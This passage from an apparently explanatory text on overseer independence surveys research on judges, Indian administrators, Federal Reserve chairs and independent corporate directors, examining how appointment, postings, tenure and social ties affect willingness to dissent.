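The contenders also wrote more dissenting opinions during vacancies, perhaps partly to get noticed. A judge can publicly disagree with colleagues and please the president in the same opinion, so frequent dissent is weak evidence that a judge is standing up to the government, even though it usually looks like independence.

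Few judges are serious candidates for the Supreme Court, and vacancies are uncommon, which limits the effect of this incentive. But trial judges may similarly hope to join an appeals court. *The Behavior of Federal Judges*, a study of both groups, notes a disagreement about whether judges should be eligible for promotion. A norm against promotion might make them more independent, but it would also remove a reason to do excellent work.

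### Control over postings

In Japan, a personnel office influences judges' careers throughout their working lives. It can reward a lower-court judge with a good post or penalise one whose rulings it dislikes, so a judge can suffer for a ruling without losing the job.

In *Why Are Japanese Judges So Conservative in Politically Charged Cases?*, Ramseyer and Rasmusen (2001) followed about 400 judges and rated the posts they received after deciding various types of case. Judges who had sided with the ruling party in politically important disputes later got better posts than those who had not. The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) was the ruling party for most of the post-war period.

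Supreme Court justices in Japan also favoured the LDP, but Ramseyer and Rasmusen (1999), in an earlier version of the paper, attributed this to how the party chose them. It appointed justices late in their careers, so it could pick people whose views it already knew and had less need to control them afterwards. Lower-court judges join young and unproven, which makes later rewards and penalties more useful.

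When left-wing critics pointed to individual judges with stalled careers, defenders of the system could blame poor judgement, low ability or bad luck. Ramseyer and Rasmusen acknowledge this, so they studied large groups of judges and adjusted for such differences. In *Judicial Independence in Civil Law Regimes* (1997), they examined 275 judges and found strong evidence that the system rewards the smartest and most productive.

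Japanese courts convict more than 99% of defendants, and judges who acquit have worse careers afterwards. In *Why is the Japanese Conviction Rate so High?*, Ramseyer and Rasmusen (2001) found that the judges who suffered had acquitted because of how they interpreted a statute or the constitution, often in politically charged cases. They found no such penalty for judges who acquitted because prosecutors had charged the wrong person. A general bias towards conviction would have hurt both groups.

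Other scholars dispute the political explanation. The legal scholar John Haley, for example, has argued that senior judges run the personnel system with little interference from politicians. If he is right, judges with poor postings may have offended their own superiors rather than the LDP. Judges would still have a career reason to conform, but the pressure would come from inside the judiciary.

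The evidence on postings also concerns what happened to judges after they ruled. It shows that defying the government could hurt a judge's career, but not how many judges changed a ruling to avoid that harm. Some judges who won good posts surely agreed with the government.

### Who appoints and who can dismiss

Until April 2010, Pakistan's president chose the judges of the High Courts, which hear most claims against the government. A constitutional amendment then gave the choice to a commission on which judges held six of the nine seats. Before and after the change, only fellow judges could remove a judge, and 91% of judges served until the compulsory retirement age of 62.

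In *The impact of Presidential appointment of judges*, Mehmood (2021) took a random sample of about 8,500 cases decided between 1986 and 2019 and had a law firm record whether the government won. The government won about half of the cases before the reform and about 40% afterwards. The drop alone is weak evidence of the reform's effect, because Pakistan had also returned from military to civilian rule in 2008.

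Retirement ages provided a better comparison. Each court had separate benches for property, tax, human rights and criminal cases, with about seven judges each. Some benches had judges who retired at 62 in 2010, and the commission chose their replacements, while other benches kept all the judges presidents had chosen. Which benches lost judges depended on birthdays, which should have been unrelated to how the benches treated the government.

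For every 10% of a bench's judges who reached retirement age in 2010, the government's win rate fell by about 2 percentage points. At that rate, replacing one judge out of seven would lower it by about 3 points. Replacing the whole bench would lower it by about 20 points if the estimate held that far, but on the average bench only 11.5% of judges retired that year.

The arrival of new judges does not seem to explain the decline by itself, because retirements in 2007, 2008 and 2009, when the president still chose the replacements, had no such effect. Win rates fell in disputes over human rights and government seizures of land, but not in ordinary criminal cases, which matter less to politicians. Hashimoto, Park and Wu (2024), in *Computational Reproducibility of "The Impact of Presidential Appointment of Judges"*, reran the analysis behind the published version of the study and found only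 minor errors. This confirms the calculations but cannot prove that the benches were comparable.

Judges appointed by presidents did not rule noticeably differently after the commission's appointees joined their benches. Mehmood also found no sharp change in judges' rulings as they approached retirement. Fear of dismissal therefore seems a poor explanation for the government's earlier success. The commission's appointees were less likely than the presidents' to have run for parliament or held office in a bar association, where candidates stand for political parties.

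It is harder to say whether the presidents' appointees were deferring. A president may have picked lawyers who sincerely favoured the state, or rewarded allies who then ruled for it in return. Benches where more judges had retired in 2010 decided more cases on the evidence rather than on technicalities, and legal experts rated more of their rulings as correct. This suggests the earlier judges had sometimes stretched the law to help the government, although the ratings depend on the experts' opinions.

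In either case, stronger tenure would have changed little, because these judges already had secure tenure. Mehmood quotes S. M. Zafar, a lawyer and senator, who likewise said that judges were secure in their posts but that the president could appoint the wrong people. A commission of judges has a different weakness, since ambitious lawyers may now try to please the senior judges on it. Khan and Khan (2025) report that bar associations and many of the commission's members have raised concerns about how it works, and that these concerns often go unaddressed.

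## Career officials and central bankers who are hard to dismiss

State politicians in India cannot hire or dismiss the senior officials who run their states, so they lack the power over appointments that Pakistan's presidents had over judges. Most members of the Indian Administrative Service (IAS) enter through a competitive national examination, and independent commissions set their pay. But a state's chief minister, who heads its government, can transfer officers between posts, much as Japan's personnel office can transfer judges.

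### Transfers in India

IAS officers mainly carry out policy, but they also act as a check on politicians because they decide how to apply it. In *Traveling Agents*, Iyer and Mani (2012) give the example of a district with money for seven schools. An officer loyal to the ruling politician would build all seven where the politician wants them, while a skilled officer with an independent reputation would build them where the need is greatest, which may or may not suit the politician.

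Their model describes how a politician chooses between two such officers for an important post. The politician wants as much useful work as possible to go where he directs it, so the skilled officer gets the post only if

s × H > L

Here H and L are the amounts of work that the skilled and loyal officers complete, and s is the share of the skilled officer's work that suits the politician. All of the loyal officer's work suits him. Suppose, using invented numbers, that L is 10, H is 15 and s is 0.6. The skilled officer is worth 9 to the politician and the loyal one is worth 10, so he appoints the loyal one, and the public loses a third of the work it could have had. If H were 20, the skilled officer would be worth 12 and would get the post.

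Ambitious young officers therefore have two routes to good postings. They can become so skilled that politicians of any party want to keep them, or they can stay loyal to one party and accept poor posts when its rivals win.

Iyer and Mani tested these ideas on the careers of 2,802 officers in 19 states between 1980 and 2004. An officer had a 53% chance of starting a new post in any year. The average posting lasted 16 months, although official guidance recommended three to five years. The constitution bars state politicians from demoting officers, but most officers would feel demoted by a move from the finance department to youth affairs. Protection against dismissal does not prevent such a move, so a bad posting belongs in k in the decision rule.

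When a new chief minister took office, the chance of a transfer that year rose by about 5 percentage points, with most of the extra moves in the first four months. The increase was almost as large when the chief minister arrived without an election, so these were not just routine moves timed to the electoral calendar. Still, 5 points is a small part of the 53 percent chance of a transfer. In 1936, under British rule, two-thirds of district officers had held their posts for less than a year, so frequent transfers are partly an old administrative habit.

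Skill gave some protection. For officers who had ranked in the top 20 of their year's recruits, the increase under a new chief minister was 2.2 points smaller. These officers also spent more time in training, and senior officials were more likely to approve them for high posts in the central government.

Iyer and Mani studied loyalty in Uttar Pradesh and Uttarakhand, where parties appealed to particular castes. An officer was nearly 7 percentage points more likely to hold an important post when the chief minister's party drew its support from the officer's own caste. They compared the same officer under different chief ministers, so differences in talent between officers cannot explain the result. Over their whole careers, the top-ranked recruits did not hold more important posts, on average, than their colleagues.

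Chief ministers seem to have wanted at least one loyal person in each district, either a state legislator or the district officer, who oversees law and order, disaster relief and development for a typical population of 1.5 million. Iyer and Mani found that when a new chief minister took office, an officer's probability of being transferred rose by 13.8 percentage points if none of the district's legislators belonged to the chief minister's party. If all of them did, it rose by only 3.7 points, which could be due to chance. New leaders also often bring in people they work well with, which need not be a way of controlling anyone, but personal rapport with the chief minister should not depend on who the local legislators are.

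This is good evidence that politicians used postings to gain control, but, as with the Japanese judges, it does not show how often postings led officers to change a decision. The effects on the public are also unclear. Districts with more politically driven transfers did no worse on immunisation or road building. Poverty fell more slowly in them, though Iyer and Mani treat that result as only suggestive. When the national government asked the states about a minimum two-year term for district officers, eleven agreed and ten refused.

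### Richard Nixon and Arthur Burns

The US Federal Reserve, or Fed, the country's central bank, can lower interest rates and expand the money supply, which often raises employment for a while but risks inflation later. A president facing an election may care more about the employment than the inflation. The Fed's governors serve 14-year terms, and the president cannot transfer them and can remove them only "for cause." But the chair needs a new nomination from the president every four years to keep that position.

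Richard Nixon partly blamed rising unemployment for his defeat in the 1960 election. As president in 1969, he nominated Arthur Burns, a respected economist, fellow Republican and friend, to lead the Fed. At the swearing-in, Nixon joked that he hoped Burns would independently conclude that "my views are the ones that should be followed". In private, according to his aide John Ehrlichman, Nixon mocked "the myth of the autonomous Fed" and told Burns to send messages through Ehrlichman for the sake of appearances.

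*How Richard Nixon Pressured Arthur Burns* (Abrams, 2006) transcribes Nixon's secretly recorded conversations about monetary policy from October 1971 onwards. On October 10, Nixon complained that the Fed was too cautious. Burns replied that banks already had plenty of money to lend, and he predicted a recovery. Two months later he telephoned Nixon to report that the Fed had cut its lending rate to banks for the second time in a month. He said he did this partly to push the Fed's policy committee towards "more aggressive steps". Unemployment had just risen from 5.8% to 6%.

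The committee voted unanimously for easier policy on December 14, but several members recorded doubts. Alfred Hayes, its vice chairman, urged "great caution". Only four of the twelve regional Federal Reserve banks had adopted the lower lending rate by then.

Nixon pressured Burns without threatening to dismiss him. He and his budget director, George Shultz, reminded Burns that the president chose the other governors. According to the speechwriter William Safire, the White House also leaked a proposal to enlarge the Fed's board so that Nixon could appoint a majority. It planted a false story that Burns wanted a large pay rise, when he had suggested a pay cut. In February 1972 Nixon told Burns, "I really don't care what you do in April." Abrams explains that monetary policy works with a delay, so anything the Fed did after April would affect the economy only after the November election.

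These tactics threatened Burns's influence, reputation and friendship with the president, all of which count toward k. Burns wrote in his diary in July 1971 that he had seen "uncontrolled cruelty" in Nixon's face. But he also felt loyal to Nixon. In a conversation that March, he said that he had come to Washington partly to work with Nixon and help him (*Richard Nixon and Arthur F. Burns on 19 March 1971*, University of Virginia Press).

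### Did Burns defer or make a mistake?

Burns may have eased policy because he thought it was right. He told Congress in August 1971 that the rules of economics were "not working in quite the way they used to", because a weak economy had failed to slow inflation. He had been calling for government limits on wages and prices since May 1970, against the advice of Nixon's economists, and Nixon imposed them in August 1971. With controls holding prices down, Burns could reasonably have expected cheaper credit to create jobs with little inflation. Many respected economists also thought that unemployment of about 6% left plenty of room for growth.

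If that was Burns's reasoning, he agreed with Nixon, and both made a serious mistake. Inflation rose from 3.6% in 1972 to 9.6% in 1973, as the government removed the controls, and to 11.8% in 1974. But Nixon may have acted knowingly. Abrams and Butkiewicz (2012), in *The Political Business Cycle*, concluded from further recordings that he understood the long-term risks and accepted them to win re-election.

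Abrams doubts that Burns's judgement alone explains the easing, because Burns had warned against reckless monetary policy in a 1957 book. The committee's votes also suggest deference, since most dissenting votes favoured tighter policy before Nixon's re-election and easier policy after it. Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, reports that members cast 22 dissenting votes between Burns's arrival and the re-election, 20 of them for tighter policy. They cast another 17 between the election and Nixon's resignation in 1974, 12 of them for easier policy.

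But inflation also surged after the election, which could have led a sincere chair to tighten policy. Drechsel found no admission in Burns's diary that he had changed policy because of Nixon, and Abrams thinks the question may never be settled. Burns's colleagues had the same economic data in December 1971 but were reluctant, which suggests he went further than the data required. The most plausible explanation is that Nixon pushed him further in a direction he already favoured.

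### Measuring pressure across presidents

Drechsel used presidents' daily schedules to count their meetings and calls with Fed officials between 1933 and 2016. He found more than 800, of which Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had six. Many contacts were innocent, since a president may want advice during a recession. The count alone therefore does not measure pressure.

Drechsel built a statistical model of contacts, interest rates, prices and economic activity to separate pressure from ordinary consultation. He defined an increase in pressure as an unexpected rise in contacts accompanied by lower interest rates and higher prices. He also assumed that pressure was the main cause of the spike in contacts in late 1971, when Nixon and Burns met 17 times in one quarter.

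In the model, pressure that produces ten extra contacts in a quarter lowers interest rates by one percentage point at first and leaves prices about 4% higher after several years. Half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, would raise prices by about 7% over a decade. Drechsel found little sign that the economy grew faster as a result. He also estimated that pressure had added to inflation under Lyndon Johnson, Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter, but hardly at all under Clinton.

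The model's estimates describe how successful pressure harms the public. Drechsel assumed that Burns deferred, so the model can't be used to test whether he did. It also can't show how often Fed chairs give in. If a president pressed for lower rates and the chair refused, rates would not fall and the episode would not fit the definition.

Counting private contacts also misses pressure that a president applies in public. Fed chairs' calendars show only nine contacts with Donald Trump during his first term, but he criticised the Fed so often on Twitter that other economists have used his tweets to measure political pressure.

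### Resistance at the Fed in 2025 and 2026

Trump demanded much lower interest rates after returning to office in January 2025. The Fed, under Jerome Powell, kept its main rate unchanged until September. In January 2026 Powell announced that the Justice Department had threatened him with criminal charges over his testimony to Congress about building renovations. He said the real reason was the Fed's refusal to set rates as the president wished.

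Trump had first nominated Powell as chair in 2017, but gratitude did not guarantee deference. Powell also had less to lose than Burns, because his term as chair was due to end in May 2026 and Trump had made clear that he would not reappoint him. The Fed cut rates three times in late 2025, but the job market was weakening, so those cuts are poor evidence that Powell gave in.

In August 2025, Trump told Fed governor Lisa Cook that he was removing her over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before joining the Fed. PBS's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can keep her job for now* (2026) notes that she denied them. Cook sued, and a federal judge let her stay in office while the case continued. By suing, she defended her own job as well as the Fed's independence, so the case is weak evidence of how she would respond to a demand for lower rates.

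The Supreme Court ruled in Cook's favour on June 29, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the president must give a governor notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, and that courts can review his reasons. The justices did not decide whether the allegations against Cook, if true, would justify removing her.

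Trump soon tried again to fire Cook. By August 7 the White House had demanded a response from her, according to ABC News' *Trump moving forward with attempt to fire Lisa Cook* (2026). Raw Story's *Trump forces hand-picked Fed chief into brawl* (2026) described the renewed effort in October as a problem for Kevin Warsh, whom Trump had chosen to succeed Powell. Protection from removal had kept Cook in office for more than a year, but it could not stop the president from choosing a new chair.

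### When the protection itself fails

On the day Cook won, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner whom Trump had dismissed in March 2025. Both women had relied on laws that allowed removal only for cause.

| | Slaughter (FTC) | Cook (Fed) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of term | 7 years | 14 years |
| Trump's stated reason | Her service did not fit his administration's priorities | Alleged mortgage fraud before she took office |
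| In office during the lawsuit | No, once the Supreme Court intervened | Yes |
| Ruling on the protection | Unconstitutional, 6–3 | Constitutional, 5–4 |

The majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* classed the FTC's rule-writing, enforcement and lawsuits as executive power, which puts the agency's members under the president's control. The majority in *Trump v. Cook* made an exception for the Fed because it resembles the national banks Congress created in the country's early decades, which had some independence from politicians.

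The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that, after the ruling, the president can probably remove members of dozens of agencies similar to the FTC at will. Trump had dismissed dozens of such officials and many inspectors general before the ruling.

The Fed's exception may also be fragile. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official quoted by News From The States, called the decision "cold comfort" because it was so close and rested on narrow procedural grounds. But the opposition to the Fed's independence is weaker than the 5–4 vote suggests. Of the four dissenters, only Justice Clarence Thomas indicated that he would strike down the protection if he had to decide the question. The others objected mainly to how much the majority had decided so early in the case.

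Officials who are thinking of defying a president must now judge whether their legal protection will last, and doubts about it can silence them even while the law remains in force. In the first section's example, an overseer with a 0.5 chance of success objected when the career penalty c was zero and stayed silent when it was 3. If the overseer expects protection to fail with probability p, the expected penalty is 3p, so the overseer objects only if p is below one-third.

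Ordinary civil servants face similar uncertainty. Most can be fired only for a stated reason and can appeal to an independent board. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal employment rules, issued a final rule creating a category called Schedule Policy/Career for career officials who influence policy. If the president moves an official's post into this category, the official loses both protections. The agency expected the change to affect about 50,000 posts, or roughly 2% of the federal workforce.

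The justices in *Slaughter* did not decide whether Congress may protect civil servants from dismissal, but the Congressional Research Service warns that their reasoning could threaten those protections too. A later president could restore protections lost under the rule by withdrawing it, as Joe Biden did in 2021 with a similar order that Trump had issued near the end of his first term. But if the Supreme Court held that the Constitution forbids such protections, neither a new president nor an ordinary act of Congress could restore them.

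## Independent directors on company boards

A company's shareholders elect its board of directors, and the board hires the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them. The chief executive is therefore the principal, and the shareholders are the beneficiaries. A chief executive usually has some say over who joins the board and who stays, but cannot transfer an awkward director to a worse post, as an Indian chief minister can with an official.

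Until the 1970s, company executives held most board seats in the United States, so most directors had to check their own boss. Reformers wanted outsiders to do the job. Gordon (2007), in *The Rise of Independent Directors in the United States, 1950-2005*, found that independent directors' share of seats at large public companies rose from about 20% in 1950 to 75% in 2005. Avci, Schipani and Seyhun (2018), in *The Elusive Monitoring Function of Independent Directors*, reported that by 2017 the chief executive was the only insider on most boards in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

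### What "independent" means

In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq drew up rules that require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Under the New York rules, a director counts as independent only if the board decides that they have no "material relationship" with the company. A director is automatically disqualified if, in the past three years, they worked for the company or received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months, not counting board fees. Working for another firm that does a lot of business with the company also disqualifies a director. Nasdaq has a similar list of disqualifying ties.

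These rules protect a director's main livelihood, since the chief executive cannot sack someone who works elsewhere. But they allow a director to be the chief executive's friend. They also don't cover how the director got the seat, how much the director wants to keep it, or how large the board fees are. A director can still lose the seat for objecting, so c in the decision rule is lower than for an employee but not zero.

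The 2002 rules also tried to reduce chief executives' influence over board appointments by requiring independent directors to choose the nominees. Before then, many companies had no nominating committee or had the chief executive on it. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) report in *Co-opted Boards* that the share of such companies fell from about 54% in 1998 to 2% in 2010. They argue that chief executives kept some influence because they still approve the list of candidates, and shareholders almost always elect everyone on it. The investor Carl Icahn made a similar complaint in 2005, calling directors "cronies appointed by the very CEOs they're supposed to be watching".

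### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

Coles and colleagues count a director as co-opted if the director joined the board after the current chief executive took office. Co-option is the share of the board made up of these directors, so it runs from 0 to 1. Here is an invented board of ten people.

| | Joined before the chief executive took office | Joined afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
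| Independent | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Not independent | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 10 |

A board can look well protected because most of its directors are independent, even as more of them owe their arrival to the current chief executive's tenure. Suppose seven of ten directors are independent, but five of the ten joined after the chief executive took office, which makes co-option 0.5. Only three directors are independent and also predate the chief executive. If two of those three retire and new independent directors replace them, the board will still be 70% independent, but co-option will rise to 0.7 and only one independent director will predate the chief executive.

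Real boards change in much the same way. Coles and colleagues studied about 1,500 large and medium-sized US companies between 1996 and 2010. On average, 47% of directors were co-opted, meaning they had joined the board after the chief executive took office, and about 69% were independent. The co-opted share rose steadily with the chief executive's time in office, while the independent share hardly varied.

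Boards usually become more likely to remove a chief executive when the company's shares do worse than the market. This link was weaker on boards with more co-opted directors, meaning those appointed after the chief executive took office. It was about two-thirds weaker when their share of the board was 32 percentage points above average, or roughly three more directors on a ten-person board, and it almost disappeared when every director was co-opted. Companies seldom admit to firing a chief executive, so the study treated any departure before the age of 60 as forced, which must have counted some voluntary departures as dismissals. The weaker link between performance and dismissal does not mean that co-opted boards dismissed fewer chief executives overall. At average performance, the estimates suggest they dismissed more.

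The same 0.32 increase in co-option went with 7% higher pay for the chief executive, or about $345,000 a year. The extra pay does not seem to compensate for more risk, because the chief executive's wealth did not depend more heavily on the share price. Companies with more co-opted boards also spent about 3% more on assets such as buildings and equipment. That could reflect empire-building, but extra investment can also benefit shareholders. The pattern also disappeared when the study compared companies within an industry instead of following each company over time.

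The overall share of independent directors explained little about dismissals or pay. Coles and colleagues did find differences when they separated independent directors who joined before the chief executive from "co-opted" ones who joined after. Pay was higher on boards with more co-opted independent directors and lower on boards with more who joined earlier. Dismissals also followed performance more closely on boards with more of the earlier directors.

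None of this proves that co-option weakened oversight. A chief executive who has done well may stay long enough to replace directors and may also earn the board's patience during a bad year. The study adjusted for tenure and directors' inexperience, and it compared each company with itself over time, but something else could have changed at the company along with its board.

The 2002 exchange rules provided a better test. Companies without an independent majority had to create one, and they mostly did so by adding directors. Because the chief executive was already in office, every new director counted as co-opted, so a reform meant to strengthen boards raised co-option at these companies. Coles and colleagues used this forced increase and again found that co-option went with higher pay and, with less certainty, a weaker link between performance and dismissal. They did not detect an effect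 on investment. Congress and the exchanges changed many other rules at the same time. The researchers tried to account for those changes, but companies that had lacked independent majorities may have responded to them differently from other companies.

Even if co-option weakens oversight, it may not do so by causing deference. A chief executive, like Pakistan's presidents, may have picked people who already agreed. Shareholders might also benefit from such a board if it lets the chief executive pursue risky projects that take years to pay off. Coles and colleagues found preliminary signs of this in companies that rely heavily on specialised skills and research.

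### Friendship and exclusion

The date a director joined the board is a crude measure of loyalty, so Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim looked at personal connections in *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009). They checked whether directors and chief executives at the 100 largest US companies between 1996 and 2005 had things in common, such as a university, military service, a home region or an industry. By the conventional definition, 87% of the boards had an independent majority. Only 62% did when Hwang and Kim stopped counting directors with close social ties to the chief executive as independent. Boards with an independent majority by both definitions paid the chief executive less, tied pay more closely to performance and were quicker to replace a chief executive whose company did badly.

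A shared background can also mean shared opinions, so these results are ambiguous in the same way as the evidence on co-option. Two graduates of the same university may also never have met. But the study shows that many socially connected directors count as independent under the exchange rules, and that those connections are associated with gentler treatment of the chief executive.

Other directors can also punish dissent. James Westphal and Poonam Khanna surveyed directors of US companies for *Keeping Directors in Line* (2003). Some had helped reduce a chief executive's power, such as by making somebody else board chair or dismissing the chief executive. These directors reported that colleagues on other boards then invited them to fewer informal meetings, asked for their opinions less often and ignored their comments. Directors who had experienced this were less likely to support similar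 changes afterwards.

The survey relied on directors' own accounts, and colleagues may avoid directors who fight for reform because they are abrasive, rather than because of the reforms. If the reforms are the reason, though, k includes the reactions of people at companies that had nothing to do with the dispute, so better job security at one company would not protect a director from a cold reception at another.

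### What the board hears

Because voting records at US companies are private, *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) uses minutes from Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes cover 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings between 2007 and 2009 (NBER).

Boards disagreed with the chief executive only 3.3% of the time. They asked for further information or an update on 8% of the issues they discussed, and took some initiative on about another 8%. In 63% of meetings, the board did at least one of these things. The directors were therefore not entirely passive, even though they rarely voted no. The minutes also don't record any proposals that the chief executive had already dropped.

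In 99% of cases, however, the board considered only one option, so any director who had not investigated was in the position of Aghion and Tirole's uninformed overseer. It is impossible to tell from the minutes how many of these single options were good. State-controlled companies may also differ from ordinary ones, because a government can press outside the boardroom for what it wants.

Aghion and Tirole also showed why a principal might withhold information from an overseer who can say no. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), by Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, reaches a similar result for boards, which advise chief executives as well as monitoring them. In their model, the chief executive knows more about the company but wants some things that would not benefit shareholders, such as a larger business to run. The events happen in this order:

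1. Shareholders choose a board, which may be friendly to the chief executive or more independent.
2. The chief executive decides whether to share private information with it.
3. The board decides how hard to monitor. The harder it works, the more likely it is to take control of the decision.
4. The board gives advice, which is better if the chief executive has shared the information.
5. Whoever has control chooses the project.

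When a chief executive shares information, the board can give better advice, but it also has more to gain from taking control, because an informed board can choose a good project by itself. Suppose the chief executive values good advice at 2 and keeping control at 10 (these numbers are invented and simplify the model). If sharing raises a friendly board's chance of taking control by 0.1, the expected loss is 1, so the chief executive shares. If it raises a tougher board's chance by 0.4, the expected loss is 4, so the chief executive withholds the information.

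Shareholders can therefore do better with a friendlier board, which intervenes less, because the chief executive tells it more. This depends on the board needing the chief executive for information. If directors can get it from auditors, employees or regulators, the chief executive gains less by withholding it. Adams and Ferreira also considered the two-board system used in some European countries, where one board can advise and the other can monitor. A chief executive can then speak openly to the advisers without giving the monitors a reason to step in.

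Some directors stay silent for reasons other than ignorance. Avci and colleagues examined US companies that had paid large sums to settle shareholder lawsuits alleging fraud. During the periods covered by the lawsuits, independent directors, like managers, sold their own shares heavily and made unusually large profits. Avci and colleagues conclude that management had co-opted these directors. The profits alone do not prove that the directors knew of a problem, because anyone who sells before a fraud comes to light gets an inflated price. The heavy selling is more suspicious, but a director who uses inside knowledge to protect their own money without warning shareholders may be acting from greed rather than deference to the chief executive.

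### Dissent in Chinese companies

China has required listed companies to disclose directors' dissenting votes since 2004. The board chair at these companies puts most proposals on the agenda and is usually more powerful than the chief executive. Independent directors serve three-year terms and can serve only two at the same company, so a director in the second term no longer needs the chair or management to support reappointment. The disclosure rule and the term limit make China a good place to study whether directors act differently in their last term.

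Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, collected every proposal between 2004 and 2012 on which at least one independent director voted against or abstained, 859 in total. They estimate that dissent occurred in about 0.6% of board meetings and that about 6% of independent directors dissented at least once.

The researchers compared directors who had voted on the same proposal to see who objected. Where independent directors disagreed with one another, the average chance that a director dissented was 34%. First-term directors were about 5 percentage points less likely to dissent than second-term colleagues. This result did not change after adjusting for years as a director in the industry, which might have helped second-term directors spot problems. First-term directors also risked their reappointment by dissenting, since companies reappointed 45% of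 dissenters and 56% of their colleagues.

This resembles the finding that US state judges favour their donors less in their final term. But the final-term effect appeared only when comparing directors who voted on the same contested proposal. In a broader sample that included companies without dissent, first-term directors, if anything, dissented slightly more often. Jiang and colleagues suggest that managers hold back dubious proposals when they expect directors to resist.

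Ma and Khanna (2013), in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, found a much sharper change at the very end of the relationship. The 60-day periods before either the director or the board chair left made up 4% of the average director's tenure but contained 27% of the dissent. The rate of dissent in these periods was about nine times the rate during the rest of a director's tenure.

The timing fits the idea that directors had been holding back, but a quarrel could produce the same pattern. A director who falls out with the chair may object and then resign, or lose the seat for objecting. Jiang and colleagues found that 10.7% of dissenters left before their terms ended, compared with 7.1% of other directors on the same boards. Chairs may also leave when a company is in trouble and directors have more to object to. The 60-day figure therefore probably overstates how much an approaching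 departure freed directors to speak.

Dissent was also more likely when the chair who had appointed the director was no longer on the board. The director was not necessarily more secure, since the new chair could still withhold reappointment. *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (2015), the published version of the study, interprets this as the end of an exchange in which directors support the chair in return for their appointment. This is some of the clearest evidence that gratitude affects overseers, and is stronger than the evidence from the US Supreme Court. However, a new chair might also bring different proposals, or arrive because the old one had failed.

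Jiang and colleagues also found that directors with social ties to the company's chair, chief executive or ultimate owner were less likely to dissent than others voting on the same proposal. They counted a shared home city or province, university years, military unit or former employer as a tie. Chairs and chief executives of other companies were the least likely of any profession to object, perhaps because they sympathised with management, and lawyers were the most likely, perhaps because they understood the legal risks.

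### Why some directors gain by objecting

The decision rule treats career consequences as a reason not to speak up, but speaking up can also improve a director's reputation. A company that wants to reassure investors may look for directors who have shown that they will object. Jiang and colleagues found that directors with more favourable or neutral press coverage, or with more board seats elsewhere, dissented more often. Younger directors did too, mainly if they already had a good reputation. Among directors with press coverage, being ten years older lowered the chance of dissent from about 46% to 23%.

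Career concerns therefore gave directors who hoped for another term a reason to please management, and those who hoped for seats at other companies a reason to impress outside investors. Life tenure or a ban on outside appointments would remove both motives and might make a reputable young director less willing to object.

Researchers disagree about whether dissent helps or harms a director's career. Jiang and colleagues found that directors who objected gained an average of 0.15 more seats at other companies over the next three years than others on the same board. The gain was concentrated among directors who had been little known. Ma and Khanna found instead that dissent made directors more likely to leave the profession, at an estimated cost of more than 10% of annual income. Jiang and colleagues measured dissent by votes, whereas they describe Ma and Khanna as using the written opinions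 that independent directors issue jointly. Both findings could also be true, with some dissenters gaining seats while others never serve again.

In a summary of their work, Khanna and Ma (2013) say directors face a dilemma because they need a public reputation for vigilance and a private one for being friendly to management. This may explain why directors who dissented tended to give mild reasons and rarely criticised managers openly.

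Regulators gave directors another reason to object. When Chinese authorities punished a company for wrongdoing, they were less likely to punish its independent directors if one of them had dissented. But most of this leniency seems to have extended to the dissenter's colleagues, so a director could stay silent, keep on good terms with the chair and still benefit from another director's dissent.

Boards passed 92% of the proposals to which a director had objected, so w looks very low if success means blocking the proposal. But publishing the objections had other effects. Press coverage of the companies rose sharply, their shares fell by about 2% to 2.6% relative to the market, banks lent them less, and the securities regulator almost always opened an investigation. A US director who loses a vote in a private meeting has no comparable way to alert outsiders, short of resigning publicly or reporting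 the matter to the authorities.

Khanna and Ma suggest that Chinese boards work harder to settle disputes before a vote because they would have to disclose any dissent, so directors probably disagree more than the records show. Directors' access to information also matters. *Network centrality and dissent voting by directors on boards* reports that directors with better connections to other boards dissented more, although the effect was weaker among independent directors.

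### When a colleague refuses first

In about 70% of the contested Chinese proposals, only one director dissented. The economist Randall Morck offered a psychological explanation for why so few directors object. In *Behavioral Finance in Corporate Governance* (2008), he drew on the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments to argue that directors obey a chief executive partly because people are inclined to obey authority, even when they have no rational reason to.

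In Milgram's best-known experiments, in the early 1960s, a scientist told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake and the other person was an actor. In one standard version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum voltage. In another version, each volunteer sat beside two actors posing as fellow volunteers, who refused to go on. Only 4 of 40 volunteers continued to the end. Obedience also fell when the scientist gave orders by telephone, and it collapsed when two scientists disagreed in front of the volunteer.

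Morck applied these findings to the boardroom. An independent director who objects might free others to do the same. A separate board chair could act as a rival authority, and committees that meet without the chief executive could distance directors from the chief executive's authority. In the decision rule, an early objection raises w for the next director, because two votes are more likely to succeed than one, and lowers k, because the second objector is not alone. Morck argues that it may also break a habit of obedience, which the rule leaves out.

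The comparison has weaknesses. Milgram's volunteers spent about an hour with a stranger, whereas directors have time to reflect, take legal advice and build relationships. Some volunteers suspected that the shocks were fake. Morck acknowledged little evidence that independent directors improved companies' results, and suggested that many supposedly independent directors were not independent. The many lone dissenters in China show that one director's objection often does not lead others to object, although voting records do not show who spoke first or whether the others had already made up their minds.

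### Elon Musk's pay at Tesla

In 2018 Tesla's board granted its chief executive, Elon Musk, share options worth up to about $56 billion, the largest pay package any public company had awarded. Musk would receive them only if the company met a series of ambitious targets, including a market value of $650 billion. Shareholders approved the package, but one shareholder, Richard Tornetta, sued on behalf of the company.

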